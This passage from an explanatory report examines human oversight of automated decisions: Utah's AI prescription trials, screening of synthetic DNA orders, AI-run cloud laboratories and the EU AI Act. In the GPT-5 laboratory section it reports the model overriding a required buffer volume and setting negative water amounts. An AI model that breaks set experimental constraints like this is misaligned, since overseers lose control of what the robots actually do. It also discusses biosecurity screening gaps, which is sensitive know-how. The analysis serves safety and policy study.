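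The state has tried to correct some of this in newer trials. On 5 October 2026 it announced three trials, including Nolla's, and a network of outside evaluators. In one of the others, August AI will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs for long-term conditions, starting with the less risky ones. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's agreement has clearer liability terms, better access to medical records and third-party evaluation. In the third trial, Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Utah also signed framework agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which could propose trials of their own.

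Doctors have more influence over these trials than they had over Doctronic's. The medical board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state. Nolla met with the board before getting approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee the review of its prescriptions. Unlike Doctronic's reviewers, that physician doesn't owe the position to the company whose software is under review.

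## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A company that fills the wrong order for synthetic DNA may endanger people with no connection to the company or its customer, whereas a wrong prescription renewal by Utah's software is most likely to harm the patient who requested it. Software approves most DNA orders automatically and passes the suspicious ones to an expert, who can question the customer and refuse the sale. This is much closer to real control than the batch signing at Cigna, but the expert sees only flagged orders, so she can't stop a dangerous one that the software fails to flag.

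### Why filling an order is a safety decision

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, whose sequence can carry the instructions for making a protein. A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a provider, a company that builds the molecule and ships it. Vaccine and drug developers rely on this service, but it could also supply part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin.

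*Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out that a newly designed protein poses no risk until somebody makes it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that many researchers therefore see synthesis as the best place to stop misuse. They note that in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting.

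A provider can't recall DNA that a customer has already used, and one wrong approval could in the worst case harm a very large number of people. The residual error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. A long record without an attack is also weak evidence that screening works, since perhaps nobody has tried. Refusing every doubtful order isn't safe either, because the people who most often order genes from dangerous viruses are presumably developing tests and vaccines against them.

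### One order, step by step

Suppose a researcher at a small vaccine company orders ten genes, one of which comes from a regulated virus. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes forms and instructions that a provider could use. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, developed these materials.

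A new customer gives her name, email, phone number, shipping address, employer and website. The provider looks for her name on government watchlists, confirms that the email works and matches her employer, and finds the address on a map.

Software then compares each gene with databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. An order with no matches goes straight into production. This is automated approval within limits set in advance by the contents of the databases and the rule for how close a match has to be.

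One of her ten genes does match, so the software sends the order to an expert for review. She fills in a second form, stating what she wants the gene for and who oversees biological safety at her company. The provider confirms her identity more carefully, perhaps with a video call or an official document, and asks for evidence such as publications, grants or a licence to work with the virus. The expert checks that this evidence is recent, consistent and relevant to the gene she ordered.

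The provider then makes the DNA or refuses, and may report the order to the authorities. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that providers are responsible for detecting suspicious orders, while governments investigate whether anyone meant harm. The expert therefore only has to decide whether there is enough reason to trust the customer, and doesn't have to prove malice.

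### What the software leaves to the expert

Most screening software measures how closely a sequence resembles known ones, but the expert has to judge what the sequence is likely to do. A gene from a dangerous bacterium may have only a routine function in the cell, as similar genes do in harmless species. To address this, some programs now sort matches by level of concern, but Carter and colleagues note that the levels aren't standardised and still require specialist knowledge to interpret.

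The programs also disagree about what to flag. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* compared four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives and common laboratory organisms. The systems agreed on more than 80% of the sequences. For the rest, up to 220,000 sequences, whether an expert saw the order could depend on which program the provider used. Ordinary orders probably contain fewer borderline cases than this collection. The researchers have since worked with others in the field on shared criteria for viruses with pandemic potential, controlled toxins and some classes of low-risk genes.

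Checking a customer's legitimacy is even harder to automate. An email address from a well-known university can be a sign of legitimacy, but providers told Carter and colleagues that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses. Software that rejected those orders would penalize customers for their circumstances instead of their conduct, as the opioid score did by counting how far a patient had travelled. A formal approval process at the customer's institution is also an imperfect sign, since some highly reputable laboratories don't have one. If an institution has no such process, the IBBIS form asks for at least two other indicators, such as being an established legal entity and providing biosafety training.

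Finally, the expert has to judge the stated purpose. Customers often write only "research purposes". Even a full answer may not help, because an expert who knows one pathogen well may know little about the next. In an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering gained new respect for professional screeners after trying to assess sequences from organisms including a plant bacterium, the malaria parasite and a harmful strain of *E. coli*.

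IBBIS's solution is to let the customer's own biosafety officer sign the form, so the provider doesn't have to assess the planned use independently. The officer should know the laboratory far better than the provider does, and is a plausible person to answer for the decision. But the signature's value depends on how thorough the review was, and an approval seldom lists every sequence a project might need. According to a Chinese summary of a report in *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects new American rules to give biosafety officers a great deal of extra work. If their employers don't hire more of them, some officers may sign forms with little review.

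### How many experts a provider needs

Providers publish very little about how many orders they flag, how long a review takes or what it costs. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a resemblance to a sequence of concern. The test measured search results from a protein database, so the share of real orders that providers flag by mistake could be much lower.

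The effect of the flag rate on staffing is easy to work out with assumed numbers. If a provider receives *N* orders a day and flags a share *r* of them, each review takes *t* hours, and one person can do *h* hours of careful review a day, then

experts needed = *N* × *r* × *t* / *h*

Suppose the provider receives 2,000 orders a day, a review takes 45 minutes, and an expert can do six hours of reviewing a day and costs $100 an hour:

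| Share of orders flagged | Reviews a day | Experts needed | Review cost, spread over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2.5 | $0.75 |
| 5% | 100 | 12.5 | $3.75 |
| 34% | 680 | 85 | $25.50 |

Making screening software flag more orders can weaken the expert review that follows. If a provider had hired three experts for a 1% flag rate and a software update raised the rate to 5%, they would have under 11 minutes for each flagged order, which is hardly enough to reach a biosafety officer by phone.

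Sorting flagged orders by level of concern would reduce the number of experts needed. If four in five were of lower concern and took ten minutes each, the provider could handle 100 flagged orders with about five experts instead of 12 or 13. The provider would then depend on the software to sort the orders correctly.

Even at a 1% flag rate, these experts would review about 5,000 orders in a working year, and quite possibly none would come from someone who meant harm. They would have even less to keep them alert than a radiologist who sees about one cancer a day.

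### Orders that no expert sees

In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that the software that DNA providers use to screen orders missed some proteins redesigned with AI. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the fixed software flagged 97% of such designs.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same group later gave four repaired programs a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The group still considers it urgent to develop other screening methods because design tools keep improving. One candidate is to predict what a protein does, regardless of what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, which should be the easiest, but the approach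 is still a research programme.

A gap in the software matters so much because expert review can't make up for it. If the software flags a share *s* of dangerous orders and the expert's detection rate on those is *d*, then

share of dangerous orders stopped = *s* × *d*

Suppose the software flags 70% of dangerous orders and the expert catches 90% of those. Together they stop 63%. A perfect expert would raise this only to 70%, while software that flagged 97% would raise it to 87% with the same expert. Adding more experts could improve only the 90% figure, so they could never stop more dangerous orders than the software flags.

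In the Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist looked at every image and so had a chance to catch what the software missed. Having experts look at every DNA order would be much less useful. A person can't tell what a protein does by reading a string of letters, so the experts would have to run the sequence through software again, probably with the same result. At 45 minutes per order, the provider in the example would also need 250 experts.

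The initial customer check covers every order, regardless of how the software classifies the sequence. But it is fairly light, because under the guidance providers ask about legitimacy and purpose only when an order is flagged. It also assumes that the customer is human, which may stop being true as laboratories let AI agents order their materials.

A provider can't learn *s* from its own records, which show only the orders that the software flagged. Somebody has to submit test orders that the system should stop, much as a laboratory could mix slides with known diagnoses into a screener's daily work. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, propose that by 2030, 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, and more than 80% should screen both orders and customers.

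### The rules in late 2026

In April 2024 the White House published a framework that made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that researchers with this funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that met the framework's standards. Providers largely attested to their own compliance and, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, could choose their own screening software.

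In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, a stricter stage of the old framework was due to begin on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised.

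The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026 and will be fully in force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and send test orders to suppliers and software makers. New benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must generally run only jobs that verified software has authorised.

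Researchers who break the rules can immediately lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. NIST's duties also depend on funding, which Drew Endy of Stanford called uncertain, according to 王.

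Here is how the main rules and proposals compare:

| Rule | Binding? | Human decision on flagged orders? | Does anyone test compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 (replaced) | As a condition of federal funding | Implied by checks on customer and use | Mostly self-declared |
| US policy, November 2026 | As a condition of federal funding | Implied, since suppliers must report concerns they can't resolve | Yes, NIST |
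| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Would bind providers generally | Left to later rules | NIST would host testing of screening tools |
| UK guidance, 2024 | No | Implied by checks on customer and use | No enforcement comparable to the American funding rule |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed 2025 | Would bind all who make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Not clear from published summaries | National authorities would audit providers |
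| Industry protocol (IGSC) | Only on companies that choose to join | Implied by checks on customer and use | Members attest to their own compliance |
| ISO 20688-2:2024 | No, unless a law or contract adopts it | Implied by checks on customer and use | Not by ISO itself |

The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to enact a combined version. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt its act in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue.

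Export controls apply to providers in more than 50 countries, and *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes them as the main means of enforcement in most places. Under these controls, regulators penalise a provider only after finding that it has shipped dangerous DNA abroad without a licence, and by then the customer has the DNA.

Carter and colleagues compared the 2024 versions of the American, British, industry and ISO screening documents on 27 practices, none of which is a requirement that a person make the final decision. Under all four, providers should verify the customer's legitimacy and the intended use, which is difficult without human judgement. But a careless provider could probably claim to comply by having software check that the customer had filled in every box. American insurance laws, by contrast, specify which person must decide.

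The new American policy's reporting rule may make up for some of this. A provider earns money only if it approves the order, so its expert may feel pressure to accept a weak explanation. Under the policy, the software company must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so the provider can no longer dismiss a flag without outsiders knowing. This is a good safeguard if somebody reads the reports. At a 1% flag rate, the provider in the example would alone generate 5,000 reports a year, nearly all about honest researchers.

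### Cost, delay and competition

Providers object more to paying for screening when their competitors don't than to screening itself. Jason Gammack, an executive at a company that makes DNA, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. Competitors that don't screen may win those sales, so Gammack wants Congress to make screening mandatory. The researchers, technologists and former officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in June also wanted Congress to do this.

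Falling prices make the problem worse. In an interview carried by KBIA, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that genes keep getting cheaper while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, because any near match takes the time of "a highly-paid employee". She argued that requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen would make screening a commercial advantage instead of a burden. The November policy follows this reasoning, but a company that sells only to private customers gains nothing from it.

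Another reply is to make the screening free. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, an automated service that charges nothing and keeps customers' sequences private, which matters to firms that fear revealing a new drug. This answers much of the objection about software costs. It doesn't cover the expert's pay, though a program with fewer false alarms would reduce her hours.

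Screening should cause little delay for most customers, who never order a sequence of concern. Those who do often have urgent work, such as studying a new outbreak. Arranging a biosafety officer's approval in advance could save them days.

Binding rules could also favour large companies, which can more easily afford specialists. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that small providers buy screening from outside firms instead of building their own. A shared service could employ separate experts on viruses, toxins and plant diseases, which no small provider could do alone. But if its software missed a dangerous sequence, every provider that relied on it would fill the order.

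## Laboratories run by AI agents

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for its customers, whereas a DNA provider only ships them molecules. The laboratory's robots carry out instructions sent over the internet, and the customer gets the data. AI systems can now write those instructions, so an experiment may finish before anyone looks at it closely. In one large published example, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed nearly 30,000 chemical mixtures, and people kept a fair amount of control by limiting in advance what it could order. Those limits worked for a harmless protein, but they offer less protection when ordinary steps could add up to a dangerous experiment.

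### Six rounds with GPT-5

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Laboratory staff break open bacteria, keep the protein-making machinery (the lysate), and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other chemicals. The best mixture is hard to predict. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper mixture using robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. The test protein glows green, so a light reading shows how much protein each mixture has made.

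In each round, GPT-5 filled in digital forms, each describing a plate with 384 wells. A plate held 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times, plus controls and reference samples. Software checked each form and converted it into instructions for the robots, which mixed the liquids, usually kept the plate at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates. GPT-5's part took about an hour per cycle, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

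Published counts of the mixtures differ. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 on 580 plates over six rounds. Smith and colleagues give 29,527 on 480 plates for those rounds, and give the larger numbers as the project's total over six months. Their counts for the individual rounds add up to 28,008.

The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that a Stanford team had reported. Ginkgo's staff share the credit with GPT-5, because they improved the DNA and the lysate after the third round. At the same point, GPT-5 was given internet access and a copy of the Stanford team's paper. Costs then fell sharply, but the changes came together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

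### What the software checked and what people did

The form for the designs set rules for the plate layout, the controls, the number of repeats, and which reagents GPT-5 could use and in what volumes. GPT-5 could search freely for designs within these limits. It couldn't write instructions for the robots, because Ginkgo's staff wrote all of them. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed, since some broke the rules.

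These rules could check whether the robots could make a mixture, but not whether it was worth making. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as the principal investigator, scored each design. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without any scoring. The AI reviewer's approval therefore seems to have been a poor indicator of a design's quality.

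People prepared the reagents, loaded the plates and made some important decisions. When GPT-5 wrote in its notes that repeats of the same mixture varied too much, staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several of them. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new reagents, and staff bought those they could find for sale. Staff also retested some of the best mixtures by hand in larger tubes. Smith and colleagues don't describe anyone approving individual mixtures before the robots made them.

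### A negative amount of water

Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American that when GPT-5 gained access to new reagents, it tried to fit in as many as possible and "set the amount of water to something negative". Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the experiment anyway, at a slightly larger total volume.

The standard recipe shows how such a design could pass a check. Each reaction has a total volume of 20 microlitres, of which 2 are buffer, 2 are DNA and 5 are lysate. That leaves 11 for everything else. If GPT-5 had called for 12 microlitres of other reagents, the water needed to reach the right total would have been

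water = 20 − 2 − 2 − 5 − 12 = −1

The volumes still add up to 20, so a check of the total alone would accept the design, but a rule against negative volumes would reject it.

In this example, leaving out the water gives a volume of 21 microlitres, so every ingredient is about 5% more dilute than the design specified. This does little harm if the record lists what the robots made, but if it lists only the design, GPT-5 would draw conclusions about a mixture the robots never made.

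Smith and colleagues give a different account of what is probably the same plate. They write that GPT-5 tried to override the required 2 microlitres of buffer to make room for more reagents, and so exceeded the total volume. They say they discovered the flaw after the plate had run, whereas the magazine reported that the technicians noticed it and chose to go ahead. Both accounts could be true if the technicians didn't tell the researchers at the time. A log of who noticed the problem, when, what they decided and what volume the robots dispensed would settle the matter.

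The technicians' decision seems sensible, since the experiment wasn't dangerous and could still produce useful data. But in another experiment, the extra liquid might overflow, or the impossible number might mean that a software error had affected the whole design. A technician can't be expected to know which, so she needs the authority to pause work on a plate and a quick way to reach someone who understands the design. The researchers later changed the form's rules to prevent the problem on every later plate, so nobody has to notice it again.

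The team found one other flawed plate. GPT-5 had converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, so each well contained only glucose and ribose and produced no protein. Smith and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1% of the plates were flawed. However, the true number could be higher than the two they found, because a mistake that lowered the yield by a tenth would look like a mediocre recipe and be harder to spot than a plate with no protein.

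### Too many steps to approve

With a dozen ingredients per mixture and four repeats, 29,527 mixtures need about 1.4 million transfers of liquid. If a scientist had to approve each transfer, at five seconds apiece, the approvals would take nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for an experiment that lasted six months. The work would consist of comparing numbers with limits, which software does better.

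Reviewing whole plates is more realistic. The robots ran about four per working day, so a person could have spent half an hour on each and might have noticed a design that made no scientific sense. But with two known flaws in 480 plates, a flaw would have come up only about every three months, and it is hard to stay alert for that long.

A reviewer can approve the goal alone in a few minutes, but may miss a hazard that arises from a combination of steps that are harmless on their own. For example, many DNA extraction kits contain guanidine salts, which can give off toxic gas if they mix with the bleach that laboratories often use to disinfect liquid waste. A reviewer who sees only the goal of extracting DNA from 500 samples may miss this danger, because finding it requires following the liquid from one step to the next.

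A customer could also combine steps deliberately. Mathew points out in *OmnyraCloud* that a series of steps that are each harmless can serve a dangerous purpose without using any synthetic DNA, so screening DNA orders would not catch it. Mathew's software examines the whole protocol, as does a similar program described in *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026). Both are hackathon prototypes, and neither would help much if a customer divided the work between several laboratories.

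### Where a person can approve

A person can intervene at five points in an automated experiment:

| Approval of | Can catch | Can miss | In the GPT-5 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | An unacceptable purpose | A dangerous method or a false account of the purpose | People chose the protein and the aim of lowering its cost |
| The protocol | Steps that are harmful in combination | Mistakes in carrying it out | Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions |
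| The materials | Dangerous ingredients | Harmful uses of ordinary ingredients | Staff obtained and loaded every reagent |
| Departures from the protocol | Unplanned changes | Changes that nobody notices | Technicians accepted the larger volume |
| Release of the product or result | False findings or a dangerous product | Harm that has already happened in the laboratory | Staff retested some of the best mixtures |

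Approving the protocol is probably the best use of an expert's time, because one protocol can cover thousands of runs and she can examine how the steps fit together. Approving materials physically limits what a robot can do, because it can't dispense something that nobody has loaded, whatever commands its software sends.

A cloud laboratory can also keep the physical product and release only the data, which protects people outside the building. The results also need checking. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, mentions a published correction that withdrew the claims of novelty for an autonomous laboratory's flagship result. A careful check before publication might have made the correction unnecessary.

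### Proposed rules, mostly untested

A roadmap for synthetic biology published in *SLAS Technology* would require human validation at every transition in the cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. The roadmap treats fully blind automation as ethically unacceptable, according to R&D World. It proposes one AI agent to design organisms, another to build them with robots, a third to analyse the data and a fourth to coordinate the others. People would keep the final say over hypotheses and would oversee biosafety.

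At four transitions per round, the GPT-5 experiment would have needed 24 approvals in six months. Scientists could easily manage that many, and an hour's wait matters little when each plate takes 20 hours to incubate. But a project can need hundreds of cycles, according to R&D World. 300 cycles would require 1,200 approvals, and a tired scientist might grant many of them without careful review. The proposal is a conceptual framework, and nobody appears to have measured how many errors its checkpoints would catch.

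*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), an August preprint, focuses more on what a person at a checkpoint could see. It warns that silent failures, gradual drift, contamination, sample mix-ups and protocols with ambiguous intent can each spoil a sound experiment. The preprint proposes that scientists set goals and limits, agents help plan, instruments report evidence that software can check, and people verify the results and make high-consequence decisions.

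*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) seems right to emphasize silent failures. It explains that an obvious failure, such as a broken device, soon stops the experiments queued behind it, while drift and contamination can build up unnoticed over many runs. Laboratories can already detect or prevent some silent failures. A reference sample of known strength can reveal drift, a sample that should contain no DNA can reveal contamination, and barcodes reduce mix-ups. Ambiguous intent is harder to catch, because the robots may follow the protocol exactly and still not do what the scientist meant.

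Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory AI company LabOS, told the trade magazine GEN that scientists should add this rule to an agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." *Agentic Laboratories of the Future* (2026), apparently the paper by Cong and colleagues that GEN quotes, calls for human approval of ambiguous, surprising or high-consequence steps. It is a perspective article and doesn't test the rule.

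The main weakness of Cong's rule is that it works only if the agent follows its instructions, and GPT-5 tried to override a required buffer volume. An agent also can't reliably escalate a line of work that it doesn't recognise as off track, as the paper acknowledges. The rule would be much stronger if separate software compared every command with the approved protocol and blocked anything extra. The laboratory would also have to decide which person may approve a departure, since human technicians accepted the larger volume.

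Cong compares scientists to passengers in a self-driving car, who choose the destination and let the car drive. But the paper points out that a car can often observe what matters on the road, while the state of an experiment may be hidden in its samples, reagents and instruments. A scientist who only sets the destination might not learn for days that the experiment has gone wrong.

### Controls built into the laboratory

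Software can check an instruction to shake a plate at 300 revolutions a minute for 30 seconds, but not one to "mix gently". *Towards autonomous biology* therefore argues for replacing ambiguous written protocols with ones that a compiler can verify, as it would a computer program.

Once a protocol is precise enough, software can test it before the laboratory runs it. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system called VERID that runs each protocol in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory. VERID enforces limits on how much each container can hold, how fast the equipment can shake and how close moving parts can get. It also rejects chemical combinations that could react dangerously, so it could catch the bleach and guanidine if its list included that pair. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) finds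 that self-driving laboratories fail most often because agents violate constraints or misjudge what is physically feasible, which are the kinds of error these checks address.

Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested two further controls on a low-cost pipetting robot. The first is a language model that checks a protocol against 22 rules, such as using a fresh pipette tip before touching a sample that must stay free of DNA. On 24 protocols it scored up to 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The researchers planted errors in 13 of the protocols and took the other 11 mostly from the manufacturer's tutorials and library. Two of those 11 turned out to reuse a tip wrongly. The test covered only errors that the rules described, so it doesn't show that the software would find a hazard nobody had thought of.

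The second control is a camera that monitors the pipette and pauses the robot if something looks wrong. It caught a missing tip in all five trials. With red or yellow dye, it caught three of five incomplete transfers in its normal mode and all five in a more expensive mode. With water, it caught none in the normal mode and one in the more expensive mode. Many liquids in a biology laboratory are also clear, so this kind of camera can't replace a pressure sensor or a control sample.

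The robot took about 13 seconds to pause because it waited for the next break in the protocol. That is fast enough to save most of a plate, but not to protect someone whose hand is in the way. A laboratory needs interlocks to protect people, because they make an action impossible under certain conditions. For example, a switch can cut power to a robot arm when somebody opens the door. Interlocks and physical emergency stops both work regardless of what the agent decides. As with insulin pumps, the stopped state must be safe, so heaters should switch off and dangerous samples should stay contained.

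Finally, a person needs a complete log. GPT-5 wrote useful notes, but a reviewer also needs independent evidence. VERID lines up each command with a video of the robot and a history of what every well contained. A list of commands isn't enough. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* notes that when an instrument stops responding, the software may be unable to determine whether the instrument carried out the last command fully, partly or not at all. If the software resends the command, a well could receive a double dose while the log shows nothing unusual. The log should also record what people changed, a point on which the accounts of the negative water disagree.

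### Who reviews a remote customer's experiment

Cloud laboratories let customers specify the exact details of an experiment themselves, unlike older contract research companies (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). According to The Guardian, Emerald and Strateos were the first to let anyone with a laptop and a credit card use a full range of research equipment, at least in theory. Ginkgo opened its own service in March 2026. Its prices started at $39 a run, which is too little to pay for much expert review.

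These companies seem to publish little about how they screen for hazards. According to *Ginkgo Cloud Lab*, a third-party listing on skills.sh written for AI agents, customers of one Ginkgo service submit a sequence of up to 1,800 DNA letters and learn whether it produces a protein. For custom work, an AI agent called EstiMate reads a description of the protocol, then gives a price and assesses whether the work is feasible. A feasible experiment isn't necessarily safe, so EstiMate's reply can't substitute for a hazard review.

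*No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* proposes that cloud laboratories screen both the DNA and the protocol, verify their customers, and agree on common standards so that a dangerous customer can't simply switch suppliers. According to the paper, this would also protect laboratory staff, who walk around the equipment and should know if someone is making a pathogen on it.

Cong thinks AI is fairly unlikely to cause physical harm by making a virus, because it would need a human accomplice. Good manufacturing rules and inspections put informed people between a design and a medicine. In a cloud laboratory, people also load reagents for every order, but they may help a dangerous customer without knowing it. They can act as a check only if the laboratory tells them what the experiment is for and lets them refuse to run it.

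Existing biosafety rules mostly assume that research involves a scientist and an institution. In the United States, institutions that receive funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must have a biosafety committee. A principal investigator tells the committee which organisms and genes she plans to use and how she will contain them. For riskier work, she must wait for its approval. She remains responsible even if software designs the individual experiments. The committee doesn't have to read every design, because it can approve a range of work and require her to come back before going beyond it.

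The NIH rules are less reliable when the customer is remote. They cover research that an NIH-funded institution conducts or sponsors, so a university scientist can't avoid them by sending her work to a cloud laboratory. But if neither a start-up nor the private laboratory it hires has NIH funding, committee review may not be required. Rules for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins apply regardless of funding, but they rely mainly on a list, and a harmful protocol can start with materials that aren't on it. The NIH rules also exempt much DNA that is outside living cells, so GPT-5's cell-free reactions would probably not have needed committee approval even with NIH funding.

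Committees usually meet every few weeks, whereas GPT-5 could propose new experiments within an hour. A cloud laboratory could ask each customer for a committee's approval and enter the committee's limits into the software that checks every order. An agent could then work at its own pace with the approved organisms, genes and procedures, and anything else would wait for the committee. If a customer had no committee, the laboratory would have to provide one or refuse the work.

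## What the law asks of the human overseer

A biosafety committee decides before an experiment starts how much freedom the scientist will have. The European Union's AI Act also requires much of the work of human control to be done before a system is first used. The provider, usually the company that develops the software, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, such as a hospital, must then assign suitable people to oversee it. These duties won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, but they are probably the most detailed attempt so far to write human control of AI into law. Two other laws, one European and one American, set quite different tests for a doctor using the same software. Several legal scholars doubt that rules of this kind protect anyone.

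### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 of the Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
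- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build these measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The list leaves out information independent of the software. A doctor who sees only a risk score could arguably have every ability on the list and still be unable to tell which scores are wrong.

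Few laws mention automation bias by name. The Act does, but it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it, and awareness does not prevent it. Even the trained doctors in the first Lahore trial often followed the planted errors. The term's scope is also unclear. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats it as overtrust in the system's outputs. That clearly includes acting on wrong advice, but a lawyer could dispute whether it includes a radiologist overlooking a cancer because the software left it unmarked.

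Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the hospital controls many of the conditions that make it worse, such as how many cases a doctor must finish in a morning.

### What the hospital must do

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Authority matters most, because a doctor who risks punishment for departing from the software arguably lacks it. "Support" could include enough time, but the article sets no minimum and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An inspector who suspected a hospital of rushing its reviewers would have no numerical limit to enforce,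 unlike an inspector of Pap smear laboratories.

Organisations can also treat the duty as paperwork. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, many teams offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who has the authority to refuse, but not whether that person has ever refused.

Hospitals must monitor the system too. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

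The Act's strictest rule on human review doesn't apply to medicine, and nothing in Article 14 requires a second reader for a mammogram. The rule covers certain systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities.

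### Which medical software counts as high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. European device law generally places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing therefore concludes that the vast majority of medical devices with AI are high-risk. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the high-risk category also includes diagnostic tests in classes B to D but excludes most devices in the lowest class.

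Some of the systems in earlier sections would probably fall outside these requirements. The Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only executes rules that people wrote, which describes many laboratory programs that release blood results. Annex III, the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A program like Cigna's PxDx refuses individual claims after treatment, so it does neither.

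A provider can't avoid the high-risk category by pointing out that a doctor makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify products by their safety role and by whether they need outside assessment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so having it doesn't make a system low-risk. The Commission should have issued final guidelines by February 2026, but it hadn't adopted them by 20 November.

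### Later dates and missing standards

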